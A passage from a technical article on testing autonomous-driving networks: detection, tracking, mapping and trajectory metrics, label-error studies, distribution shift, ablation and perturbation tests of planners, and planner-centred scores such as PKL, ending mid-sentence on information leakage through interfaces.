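*Average precision* (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, which usually raises recall and reduces precision, and plots one against the other. AP is the area under this curve, scaled so that 1 is perfect. The nuScenes version ignores the parts of the curve where either ratio is below 10%, because they are noisy. *Mean average precision* (mAP) then averages AP over the set of object classes *C* and the set of distance limits *D*:

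mAP = (1/(|C||D|)) Σ<sub>c∈C</sub> Σ<sub>d∈D</sub> AP<sub>c,d</sub>

In a test with only this cyclist and no other outputs, AP would be 1 at three limits and 0 at the fourth, an average of 0.75.

A detector can find an object and still get its speed or direction wrong. The *nuScenes detection score* (NDS) therefore adds five errors, measured on the pairs matched within 2 m: position in metres, size as 1 minus the IoU of aligned boxes, orientation in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a bicycle has a rider, as the share of wrong answers. With *e*<sub>k</sub> for the average of each error over the classes, the score is

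NDS = (1/10)[5 mAP + Σ<sub>k=1..5</sub> (1 − min(1, e<sub>k</sub>))]

Two detectors from 2019 had almost the same mAP but different NDS values. PointPillars, which uses *lidar* (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), had an mAP of 30.5% and an NDS of 45.3%, while the camera-based MonoDIS had 30.4% and 38.4%. The average velocity error was 0.32 m/s for PointPillars and 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS, a difference that matters a great deal to a prediction network that receives the velocities. However, NDS counts every error above 1 as 1, so MonoDIS gets zero for velocity and would get the same if its error were 10 m/s. Testers should therefore also report the five errors separately.

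The distance limits are also unrelated to the needs of a particular car. A cyclist reported 3.5 m too far away counts as found at the 4 m limit, although the earlier error budget allows only 1.67 m.

### Tracks: HOTA

A prediction network needs to know that the cyclist in one image is the same person as in the last, so testers must score identities as well as positions. *HOTA* (2020) introduced a measure called higher order tracking accuracy. For a similarity threshold *α*, it is

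HOTA<sub>α</sub> = √( Σ<sub>c∈TP</sub> A(c) / (TP + FN + FP) )

A(c) = TPA(c)/(TPA(c) + FNA(c) + FPA(c))

For each matched detection *c*, TPA counts the matches with the same true and reported identities as *c*. FNA counts the other appearances of the true object, which the tracker missed or gave another identity. FPA counts the other outputs with the same reported identity that belong to a different object or to none. *A*(*c*) measures how well the reported track agrees with the true one. The final score averages HOTA<sub>α</sub> over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

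Suppose the tracker finds the cyclist in all ten images but changes the identity after the sixth. *A* is 6/10 for each of the first six detections and 4/10 for each of the last four. The sum is 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 5.2, so HOTA<sub>α</sub> = √(5.2/10) = 0.72. An older measure, MOTA, is 1 minus the total number of misses, false detections and identity changes divided by the number of true objects. MOTA is 0.9 here wherever in the sequence the identity changes, even though the prediction network has lost the cyclist's history.

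The thresholds make HOTA depend on position accuracy. For points, testers often use one minus the distance in metres as the similarity. The cyclist's error of 0.67 m gives a similarity of 0.33, which passes only six of the 19 thresholds. A tracker that always made this error would score 6/19, or 0.32, even if it never changed an identity. A low HOTA can thus have different causes, and the team needs the separate detection, identity and position results to tell them apart.

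### Occupied space and segmentation: intersection over union

For an occupancy grid, the tester sets a probability above which a cell counts as occupied and compares the cells with the reference:

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN)

If the cyclist covers eight cells and the network marks nine, six of them correctly, the IoU is 6/(6 + 3 + 2) = 0.55. *Segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel or point. Testers use the same formula to calculate the IoU for each class and usually report the mean.

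The formula leaves out correctly identified empty cells because there are so many of them. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries cover 4.27% of the mapped area in nuScenes. A network that drew nothing would classify almost 96% of this area correctly but have an IoU of zero. A single IoU for all occupied cells can still depend mostly on buildings and parked lorries, because a cyclist covers so few cells.

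### Lane lines: Chamfer distance

A lane line is a series of points, and the predicted points seldom correspond one to one with those of the reference. The *Chamfer distance* avoids this problem by measuring from each point to the nearest point of the other line. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines it for two sets of points *A* and *B* as

D(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ<sub>a∈A</sub> min<sub>b∈B</sub> ‖a − b‖² + (1/|B|) Σ<sub>b∈B</sub> min<sub>a∈A</sub> ‖b − a‖²

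A predicted line counts as a match if the formula above gives a value below a set limit. Testers usually compute AP at limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m and average the results. They need to check the exact formula before comparing scores, because squaring the distances can change which lines match. If a line runs parallel to the true one at 0.6 m, the formula above gives 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is below two of the three limits. Without the squares, the sum is 1.2, which is below only one. The squared version also gives a value in square metres, although the limits are in metres.

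The Chamfer distance ignores the order of the points. If a network finds every point of a kerb but joins them in the wrong order, the line zigzags across the road and the distance is still zero. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) uses the *discrete Fréchet distance* instead. If two people step from point to point, one along each line, from start to end without turning back, this distance is the largest gap between them when they choose their steps to keep that gap as small as possible. It would be large for the zigzag. The paper reports the median over all matched lines, which, unlike a pass limit, also distinguishes a near miss from a large error.

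### Predicted paths: minADE and minFDE

Prediction networks often output several possible paths for each road user. If there are *K* paths of *T* steps each, ŷ<sup>k</sup><sub>t</sub> is the position on path *k* at step *t*, and *y*<sub>t</sub> is where the road user actually went, the two usual measures are

minADE = min<sub>k</sub> (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖ŷ<sup>k</sup><sub>t</sub> − y<sub>t</sub>‖

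minFDE = min<sub>k</sub> ‖ŷ<sup>k</sup><sub>T</sub> − y<sub>T</sub>‖

ADE stands for average displacement error and FDE for final displacement error. Both measure only the predicted path closest to the one the cyclist took, so a network is not penalized for also predicting a turn the cyclist could have made.

This choice can hide a serious fault. Suppose the cyclist rides straight on and is at (25.0, 2.0) m after one second and (30.0, 2.0) m after two. The network gives a probability of 20% to a path through (25.2, 2.0) and (30.5, 2.0) m, and 80% to one through (25.0, 1.0) and (30.0, −1.0) m, which crosses in front of the car. The minADE is 0.35 m and the minFDE is 0.5 m. Both are good values, but the planning network receives a forecast that the cyclist will probably cut across the car's path. Weighting the final errors by probability gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.5 m. A team should report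 this weighted error as well as the minimum errors. It should also report *K*, because adding paths can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Testers also use displacement to compare the car's planned path with the path a human driver took. Guan and colleagues point out that this comparison often fails to measure whether the car avoids collisions, obeys the rules or recovers from its own mistakes.

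### How an average hides a missed cyclist

Suppose a test contains 200 objects, and two networks each find 190 of them without false detections, for a recall of 95%. One network misses ten parked cars more than 50 m away. The other misses nine of those cars and a cyclist 20 m ahead. If eight of the objects are within 35 m, recall in that range is 100% for the first network and 87.5% for the second.

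Averaging over classes does not solve the problem. If the missed cyclist is one of 50 bicycles in the test, AP for bicycles falls by about two percentage points. nuScenes averages ten classes, so mAP falls by about 0.2 points, and a small improvement in detecting traffic cones would cancel that drop. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that neither mAP nor NDS takes an object's distance from the car into account, and therefore tests versions that give near objects more weight. The next element may also depend more on some objects than on others at the same distance, and measuring that requires a different kind of test.

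Separate results are easier to interpret than a weighted average. Waymo's *3d detection* page, which sets out the scoring for its public dataset, divides results by object type and by distance (under 35 m, 35 to 50 m, and over 50 m). It also separates objects with more than five lidar points from those with one to five, which are harder to find. For lane lines, *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) cuts the lines at rings around the vehicle and computes a Chamfer distance for each ring. This distance measures only the precision of matched lines, so the tester must count missing lines separately.

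Each division leaves fewer cases per group. If only six of the encounters with cyclists took place at night and the network passed all six, its failure rate at night could still be as high as 39%, by the formula used earlier for clean tests. The team should choose the important groups in advance and collect enough cases for each.

Waymo leaves labelled boxes without any lidar points out of the score, and nuScenes leaves out objects with no lidar or radar return, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). This is reasonable for comparing lidar detectors, but if a camera can see a cyclist whom the lidar misses, failing to report that cyclist does not lower the score. A team that tests a camera network for safety should count these cases separately.

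### Where references come from

Most references are labels made by people, who draw a box around each object in the images and lidar points. They can use context that a network may miss, but they overlook some objects, particularly small or half-hidden ones, and disagree about unclear ones. Saeeda (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, sorts the errors in automotive labels into 18 recurring types. Some are slips, such as a wrong class or a badly fitted box. Others start with the people who order the labels, who may give ambiguous instructions or fail to tell the labellers what the data are for.

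A team can also label recordings automatically, using a large network with no time limit. If a van hides a cyclist for half a second, this network can fill the gap using the images from before and after, while a network in a moving car does not yet have the later images. However, the labelling network may share the blind spots of the network under test, especially if both learned from the same data. If neither recognises a cargo bike, the comparison will show no error. Smoothing a path over time can also remove a real swerve. People should therefore check a random sample of the automatic labels, including images in which the labelling network found nothing.

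With a simulator, a team can also stage near-collisions that would be too dangerous on a road. However, simulated images and lidar points differ from real ones, so a network may perform better or worse than it would in traffic. The simulator's ground truth also includes objects that no sensor could see. If the tester does not remove a cyclist completely hidden behind a wall from the ground truth, the evaluation will count a miss that the network could not have avoided.

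Lane references usually come from a stored map. The tester places the map around the car using the car's estimated position, so any error in this estimate moves every lane line. Caesar and colleagues report position errors of at most 10 cm for nuScenes. This is small compared with the 0.5 m matching limit, but a team with a poorer positioning system could easily mistake positioning errors for network errors.

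### How often labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten common datasets of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained network's predictions. Five people then reviewed each flagged item or, in the two largest datasets, a random sample of them. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five reviewers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or about 6%. This is a lower bound, because the reviewers saw only flagged items. Experts who looked at 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures judged 16% of the labels to be wrong, which would bring the total close to 20%.

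When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the known label errors, the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks hardly changed. On the wrongly labelled pictures alone, the corrections almost reversed the order. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. Label errors may therefore be harmless when a test set contains few of them, but lead a team to choose the wrong network when it contains many.

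These datasets assign labels to whole items, whereas driving labels can also omit objects. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents Fixy, a tool for finding such omissions. Fixy looks for objects that a detector reports consistently over several images but that have no human label. It ranks them by how normal their size and speed are, since normal-looking objects are more likely to be real. Kang and colleagues found missing objects in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, although a leading commercial supplier had labelled it. In one 15-second scene from their own data, a complete check found 24 unlabelled objects, of which Fixy had ranked 18 (75%) among its top ten suggestions for each class. One omission was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than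 a second, that both the supplier and an internal audit had missed. The 75% detection rate comes from a single scene, and Fixy cannot suggest an object that the detector also missed.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured omissions on a larger scale in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They relabelled four image datasets, including the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. Workers marked every possible object in three rounds, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each object. This increased the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI and 5% in Cityscapes. Experts who reviewed a sample of the images found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes.

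The KITTI figure overstates the number of mistakes because Penquitt and colleagues counted objects in regions that the dataset's makers had deliberately marked to be ignored. When the team counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to the annotators, missing objects equalled 2.4% of the original total for KITTI and 3.6% for Cityscapes. These lower figures are more relevant to detecting a cyclist 20 m ahead, but the higher ones show how much a result can depend on the labelling instructions.

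Labels can also put a real object in the wrong place. A rotating lidar takes about 0.1 s to scan its surroundings, but each box has a single timestamp. If labellers fit the box to points from another moment in the scan, it will be ahead of the object or behind it. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) corrected the boxes in ten sequences from each of three datasets by looking for a path that fits the lidar points and that a vehicle could physically follow. The original boxes were up to 2.5 m out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and the errors grew with speed. The ten sequences from one dataset, Argoverse 2, were those with the fastest traffic, so the typical error is probably smaller.

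To estimate the effect on scores, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors of a similar size to the Argoverse 2 test labels. The AP of the VoxelNeXt detector fell from 30.5 to 26.0, although the detector itself had not changed. This 4.5-point drop is larger than the detector's original lead of 2.3 points over the previous best method. At 5 m/s, the cyclist in the example travels 0.5 m during one scan. If the reference could be wrong by that much, only 1.17 m of the 1.67 m error budget would remain for the network.

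A team that can't relabel everything can start with the outputs that disagree with the labels. Penquitt and colleagues compared three purpose-built methods for finding label errors with a simple one that ranks a detector's unmatched outputs by confidence. The simple method performed best on all four datasets. With the best threshold for KITTI, 57% of the items it flagged were real label errors, and it found 62% of all such errors. For Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. This is accurate enough to guide a reviewer, but not to correct labels automatically. Unless someone also checks a random sample of matched outputs, the corrections will tend to favour the detector that produced the list.

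### Current scores and what happens under shift

For lane maps, *DAMap* (2025) reports an mAP of 72.6 on nuScenes. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported 30.1 for their network, using one set of camera images at a time, compared with 26.7 for an earlier design. The gap between 72.6 and 30.1 is probably due mainly to the choice of test roads. In the original nuScenes split, 79.4% of the test samples come from within 5 m of a place in the training data, so a network can score well by memorising the road. Zheng and colleagues used a split that reduces this to 0.9%. On Argoverse 2, where the corresponding split has no overlap, their network scored 58.3.

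These are different networks, so their scores do not measure the effect of the shift. *Inferring Driving Maps by Deep Learning-based Trail Map Extraction* (2025) tested the same methods on both divisions of nuScenes, scoring the centre lines of lanes. The score of its own method, which uses the paths that vehicles have driven, fell from 56.4 to 44.6. The reported margins imply that the score of MapTRv2, a common camera-based network, fell from about 53 to about 31, a loss of more than 40%. Both divisions come from the same two cities, so the loss in a third city could be greater.

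For object detection, Penquitt and colleagues changed the labels but not the images. On KITTI, the score of RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which takes the names of the objects to look for as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first among the six detectors. They conclude that rankings are largely stable across their four datasets, but on KITTI the top-ranked detector depended on the labels.

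| Output | Method | Original test | Changed test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centre lines | MapTRv2 | About 53 | About 31 | Roads away from the training data |
| Lane centre lines | Driven paths | 56.4 | 44.6 | The same |
| Objects in KITTI | RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | More complete labels |
| Objects in KITTI | Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | The same |

Zheng and colleagues kept the original nuScenes split for their tests on objects, reasoning that cars and people move while lane lines stay in place. This reasoning addresses the memorization of locations but not other kinds of shift, such as the change of scanner that caused errors in the retinal system.

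When a score falls on new roads, the team needs to know whether the network had memorised places or had simply never seen roads of that shape. The two are hard to separate because nearby roads also tend to look alike. Hubbertz and colleagues first select test samples near to and far from the training locations, so that both groups resemble the training roads equally closely in shape. They then compare the median Fréchet distances *M* of the two groups:

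O<sub>loc</sub> = (M<sub>far</sub> − M<sub>near</sub>)/M<sub>near</sub>

If the median error is 0.8 m near the training locations and 1.2 m far from them, the score is 0.5, meaning that the error is 50% larger in unfamiliar places even though the roads have similar shapes. A second test uses only the distant samples to measure how quickly the error grows as road shapes become less like those in the training data. A network that fails this test needs training data with more varied junctions and bends, and more recordings of the same kinds of road would do little to help.

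## Finding out whether the next element depends on the output

An accurate output at an interface is valuable only if the next element uses it. The planning network might ignore the object list and rely on learned features instead. It might also react strongly to an error that barely changes the score. If the perception network reports the cyclist 0.4 m too close to the car's path, the detection still counts as correct at all four nuScenes distance limits, but the car may brake unnecessarily. Guan and colleagues call such interfaces brittle, and point out that prediction networks may also produce forecasts that the planner can't use effectively.

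Engineers can investigate this by changing the output and measuring what the next element does.

### Replacing, disturbing and removing an output

The team first freezes the networks, chooses a set of recorded or simulated cases and runs each one twice without any changes. The difference between the two runs shows how much the result varies by chance. The team then edits the output at one interface, leaves everything else alone and measures how far the planned path moves:

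D = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖y′<sub>t</sub> − y<sub>t</sub>‖

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the planned position at step *t* with the original output, *y*′<sub>t</sub> is the position with the edited output, and *T* is the number of steps. *D* shows only whether the plan changed. To find out whether it improved, the team needs a measure such as the clearance to the cyclist, or a closed-loop simulation.

The most direct edit is to replace the network's output with ground truth. Suppose the perception network places the cyclist 3.0 m to the right and the true distance is 2.0 m. The team writes 2.0 m into the object list and reruns the planner. If the car now leaves more room, the position error affected the plan. If the path stays the same, the planner may not use the position, or it may have left enough room in both cases. The path can also get worse if two errors had been cancelling out. The test is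 uninformative when the list was already correct, because the edit changes nothing.

Adding controlled errors shows how sensitive the planner is. The team moves the cyclist by 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 m, first towards the car's path and then away from it, and plots *D* against the size of the error. If the curve is steep, the pass criterion needs a strict limit on that error. A flat curve may mean that the planner tolerates the error or that it doesn't use the list, so the team should also try an error that would affect any planner using the list, such as placing the cyclist directly in front of the car.

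In a removal test, the team deletes the cyclist from the list or blocks the whole hand-over. If the car still steers around the cyclist, the information is arriving by another route, and the team has to block both routes to see what the planner does without it. The removal test shows what the existing planner relies on. If the team first retrains the planner with the output removed, the test instead shows whether a planner could learn to do without that output.

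| Edit | If the plan changes | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute ground truth | The original error affected the plan | The planner ignores the output, or the error was harmless |
| Add an error | The planner is sensitive to errors of this kind and size | The planner tolerates the error or ignores the output |
| Remove the output | The planner relied on it, or the gap itself upset the planner | The planner ignores it or has another source |

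An edited input may be unlike anything in the next element's training data. A planner that has never received an object list full of zeros may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if it normally makes little use of the list. A cyclist who jumps sideways in a single image is also unrealistic. Safer tests replace an output with a real one from a similar scene, use errors that the element under assessment actually makes, and keep those errors consistent over time. As a control, the team can make an edit of the same size to something irrelevant, such as a parked car behind the vehicle. If the planned path changes just as much, the planner is reacting to the editing itself.

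### How often a module's error causes a collision

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied controlled errors and substitution to Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. They added random errors to the output of one module at a time in 100 scenarios that Pylot had driven normally, and repeated each experiment three times.

| Disturbed output | Smallest error | Runs that failed | Largest error | Runs that failed |
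|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object boxes | 10% | 3% | 50% | 19% |
| Predicted paths | 0.1 m | 1% | 1.0 m | 45% |
| Planned path | 0.1 m | 3% | 0.5 m | 31% |

Small errors rarely mattered, but the failure rate for predicted paths reached 17% with errors of 0.5 m and 45% with errors of 1.0 m. These figures cannbe used to rank the modules, because a 50% change to a box and a 1 m shift of a path have no common scale. Random errors at individual points may also produce zigzag paths, which a real prediction network would seldom output.

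MoDitector itself is a search program that looks for collisions caused by one chosen module. It varies the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles, runs each scenario and favours those with a high score:

φ = Σ<sub>t</sub> (δ<sub>t</sub><sup>target</sup> − δ̄<sub>t</sub><sup>others</sup>) − d<sub>min</sub>

The sum covers the last 0.5 s of the scenario. *δ*<sup>target</sup> is the error of the chosen module, *δ̄*<sup>others</sup> is the average error of the other modules, and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the car's closest distance to another object. A collision counts only if the chosen module exceeds its error threshold in this period and no other module does. To keep perception errors out of the prediction error, the program shifts the true path by the perception error before comparing it with the forecast. If perception places the cyclist 1 m too far to the right, a forecast that is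 also 1 m too far to the right counts as correct.

In three-hour runs, the search found 217 such collisions on average across the four modules and four traffic situations. The best tool that Wang, Cheng and colleagues compared it with found 79. They then reran each collision with ground truth in place of the faulty output. This prevented 89% of the collisions attributed to perception and 89% of those attributed to prediction. In the rest, the later modules made unsafe decisions even with correct information.

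The 89% figures are good evidence that the search identified the right module, but they apply only to collisions with a single faulty module. Of 363 failures that two older search tools produced, 237 did not meet this condition, typically because several modules had erred. The repair rate for planning and control was 100%, but that test used immediate braking as the substitute for ground truth. Since braking prevents many collisions whatever their cause, this result is weak evidence of which module was at fault.

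### What the UniAD ablations measured

An *ablation* is an experiment that leaves out part of a system to measure its contribution. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced UniAD, compares versions of it trained with different sets of tasks. It scores their planned paths on nuScenes recordings by how far they are from the human driver's path and how often they would hit another object.

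| Tasks in training | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planning, tracking, mapping and motion prediction | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same and occupancy prediction | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All five tasks, but with separate output heads | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The version with separate heads did worse than planning alone, which suggests that the benefit came from connecting the tasks and not just from training on more labels. The paper concludes that safe planning requires both motion and occupancy prediction. But none of these versions combined planning with occupancy prediction and left out motion prediction, so the comparison can't show whether occupancy prediction would have been enough.

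Each version was trained separately, so the table shows how the tasks affect what the network learns, but not how much a finished planner relies on each output. The paper also mentions a case where the planned path stayed reasonable although tracking had missed objects, which would be surprising if the planner depended entirely on the tracks.

### Planners that scored well without cameras

The scores in these ablations turned out to be a poor test of whether a planner uses perception. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner called AD-MLP that has no camera or lidar input. Its input is 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A three-layer network turns these numbers into a path for the next three seconds.

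AD-MLP had an average path error of 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a modular end-to-end system that uses cameras, and 1.03 m for UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.19%, against 0.14% for VAD, a difference of only two or three of 4,819 samples. The collision test was too imprecise to measure such a small difference reliably. It divided the road into 0.5 m cells, which made it wrongly count about 2% of the human drivers' real paths as collisions.

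The command helped AD-MLP somewhat, because the standard procedure derives it from where the car actually went in the next three seconds. Without the command, the path error rose to 0.35 m, still slightly lower than VAD's. Zhai and colleagues describe their planner as an impractical toy. They built it to show that the test could not distinguish a planner that receives information about the road from one that does not.

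In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the cause. *Ego status* is the car's motion, such as its velocity, acceleration and rate of turn. They removed the car's recent path from AD-MLP's inputs because a human driver had produced it, and the planner still matched VAD and UniAD. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing its current motion is often close to what the driver did.

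They then edited the inputs of a trained VAD planner that received ego status:

| Edit | Detection score (NDS) | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| All camera images blank | 0% | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed input halved | 45.5% | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed input increased by half | 45.5% | 3.20 m | 3.08% |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its path error rose by only 9 cm. An interface test would have shown a complete failure of perception, while the usual planning score would have shown little wrong. A planner should respond to speed, so the large effect of the last two edits is not a fault in itself, but it is worrying that intact camera images did so little to correct a false speed. Blank images are highly unnatural, which strengthens the result here because even such an extreme edit changed the plan only slightly.

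A system can still use ego status even if its planner doesn't receive it directly. The published version of UniAD used ego status when computing the camera features. Its path error was 0.66 m, compared with 1.03 m without any ego status and 0.46 m when the planner also received it.

Li and colleagues also built BEV-Planner, a simple network that plans directly from camera features and needs no labels for objects or maps. Without ego status, it had a path error of 0.55 m and a collision rate of 0.59%, both lower than UniAD's 1.03 m and 0.77%. But neither of these usual measures counts paths that cross the edge of the road, which made up 4.26% of BEV-Planner's paths and 1.93% of UniAD's.

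Adding a mapping task to BEV-Planner raised the overall collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89% but lowered the rate during turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only about 13% of the evaluation data, so the overall rate did not show this improvement. A team testing whether a planner depends on lane lines should choose cases where the lines ought to matter.

Li and colleagues also used the new measure to identify a side effect in UniAD. After planning a path, UniAD adjusts it to avoid cells that its occupancy network marks as occupied. This step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased the share of paths crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

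### What closed-loop tests and later systems changed

Newer benchmarks do more than compare a planned path with the human driver's. NAVSIM scores planned paths in a simulation based on real recordings, in which other road users do not react to the car. Bench2Drive tests closed-loop driving in CARLA, with 44 types of interaction such as cutting in and overtaking. More elaborate interfaces brought no clear advantage on NAVSIM. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports scores of 83.4 for UniAD and 84.0 for both PARA-Drive and TransFuser, a simpler system. All three scored about 10 points below a human driver.

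*Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful source of evidence about individual modules. Ji and colleagues connected UniAD's mapping, tracking and occupancy modules directly to its planner, so they could remove one module without cutting off the others. They then drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes, each about 150 m long. CARLA normally waits while a network computes, but Ji and colleagues let the traffic keep moving, so a slow network reacted late. The driving score is the share of the route completed, with a penalty for each violation.

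| Removed | UniAD's driving score | VAD's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.69 | 31.92 |
| Occupancy prediction | 35.89 | Not tested |
| Mapping | 32.24 | 21.53 |
| Motion prediction | 28.81 | 19.65 |
| Occupancy and motion prediction | 17.24 | Not tested |
| All of the modules above that the system has | 16.80 | 17.63 |

Removing occupancy prediction improved UniAD's driving, although adding it had reduced collisions the most in the original ablations. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to no longer adjusting the path, which could take more than 150 ms whenever the occupancy network indicated a possible collision. The car was therefore slowest to react when it had the least time. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. With a constant delay, UniAD scored 33.50 at two images per second and 35.59 at three, but with its real, uneven delays it scored only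 30.69 at an average of 2.31 images per second.

Removing motion prediction alone lowered UniAD's score by 1.88 points. That drop may be due to chance, since scores in the constant-delay experiment varied by about as much between neighbouring speeds. When occupancy prediction had already been removed, removing motion prediction lowered the score by 18.65 points. Each module can apparently substitute in part for the other, so a team that removed only one at a time would have missed most of the dependence.

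A total score can also hide a dangerous change. UniAD's total score rose slightly without mapping, but its collision rate increased, and 55% of the collisions were with fixed structures.

Some recent systems avoid ego status. *UniLION* (2025) reports planning without it, with a collision rate of 0.18% on nuScenes. This removes one shortcut, but the high share of straight driving in nuScenes remains. *MAP* (2025) describes an existing system in which disabling the outputs of several perception modules made planning only marginally worse, and suggests that the system may not have used these outputs effectively. Yet it also proposes restoring some of the modules to its own slimmer design to improve collision avoidance, so a small average effect is not enough reason to discard a module.

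In *DriveMamba* (2026), noisy predictions reduced the detection mAP from 34.8 to 32.4, while the planning error rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the planner is robust to such errors or hardly uses the predictions.

### Scoring perception by its effect on a planner

If the next element's response matters most, a team can build it into the score. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed the *planning KL divergence* (PKL). A test planner receives the true objects and then the detected ones, and PKL measures how much its plan changes. The planner divides the area around the car into cells of 0.3 by 0.3 m and gives the probability that the car will be in each one at a series of moments over the next four seconds. For a detector *A* with sensor data *s*, and true objects *o*\*, the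 score is

PKL(A) = Σ<sub>Δ</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( p(x<sub>t+Δ</sub> | o\*) ‖ p(x<sub>t+Δ</sub> | A(s)) )

D<sub>KL</sub>(P ‖ Q) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) ln( P(x)/Q(x) )

The first sum runs over the future moments Δ, and *x* is the car's position. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher values are worse.

Suppose the planner can only slow down or continue. Given the true objects, it assigns these options probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector misses the cyclist, the probabilities become 20% and 80%, and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If it misses a distant parked car instead, they might become 88% and 12%, for a divergence of only 0.002, even though the two misses could lower average precision equally.

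Philion and colleagues generated 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked two sets of detection errors in opposite order of danger. In 79% of 730 responses, people's ranking matched PKL's. The participants were online workers, and comments suggested that some had not understood the task. Human agreement with PKL also doesn't show that a detector with a better PKL makes a car safer.

PKL inherits the faults of its planner. If the planner ignored cyclists, PKL would not penalise a detector for missing all of them. The planner of Philion and colleagues was rather inaccurate, with its most likely position 1.27 m from the true one on average. It also had no route to follow. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that it may therefore be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction, and recommends adding the route. The score also depends on context. For one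 detector, PKL was 0.77 over all scenes but 0.13 when the car was standing still, although the detector's mAP was nearly the same.

A planner that outputs a single path gives every other position a probability of zero, so the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the path moves to another cell. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids this kind of measure because such measures assume real randomness in the controller or the data.

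*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a later metric, TIP, that measures how a perception error changes the planner's costs, the numbers it uses to compare possible paths. In one example, false objects near the car greatly changed the costs but hardly affected the chosen path, so the error counted as serious under TIP but not under PKL. Such an error could matter in a slightly different scene where two paths had closer costs. The costs still come from a particular planner, though.

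Planner-centred scores have not clearly proved better at predicting how a car will drive. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* reports tests of 16 detectors in CARLA, all connected to the same planner. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each measure and the results on 36 routes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Measure | Driving score | Number of collisions |
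|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's final point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The ordinary detection scores did better even though the planner-centred measures used the same planner that drove the car. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The experiment did not include PKL, and with 16 detectors the smaller differences may be due to chance. For now, a planner-centred score is best used alongside ordinary accuracy measures, to find individual errors worth investigating.

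### When a readable output carries hidden information

The next element may depend on an output for information other than its stated meaning. This is a known problem in *concept bottleneck models*, which predict properties that people can name and then make the final decision from these alone. An object list between perception and planning works in much the same way. *Leakage* occurs when the intermediate values also carry information that their names do not indicate.

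Suppose the planner's braking should depend on whether the road is wet, but the interface carries only the distance to the cyclist. During joint training, the perception network could learn to output 20.000 m on a dry road and 20.001 m on a wet one, and the planner could learn to brake earlier for the second value. The one-millimetre difference would barely affect the position error, so the output would look accurate, and a person reading it would not realise that it also described the road surface.

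In general, leakage exists if the output *ĉ* helps to predict the final answer *y* even when the true value *c* is already known. In the notation of information theory, this means

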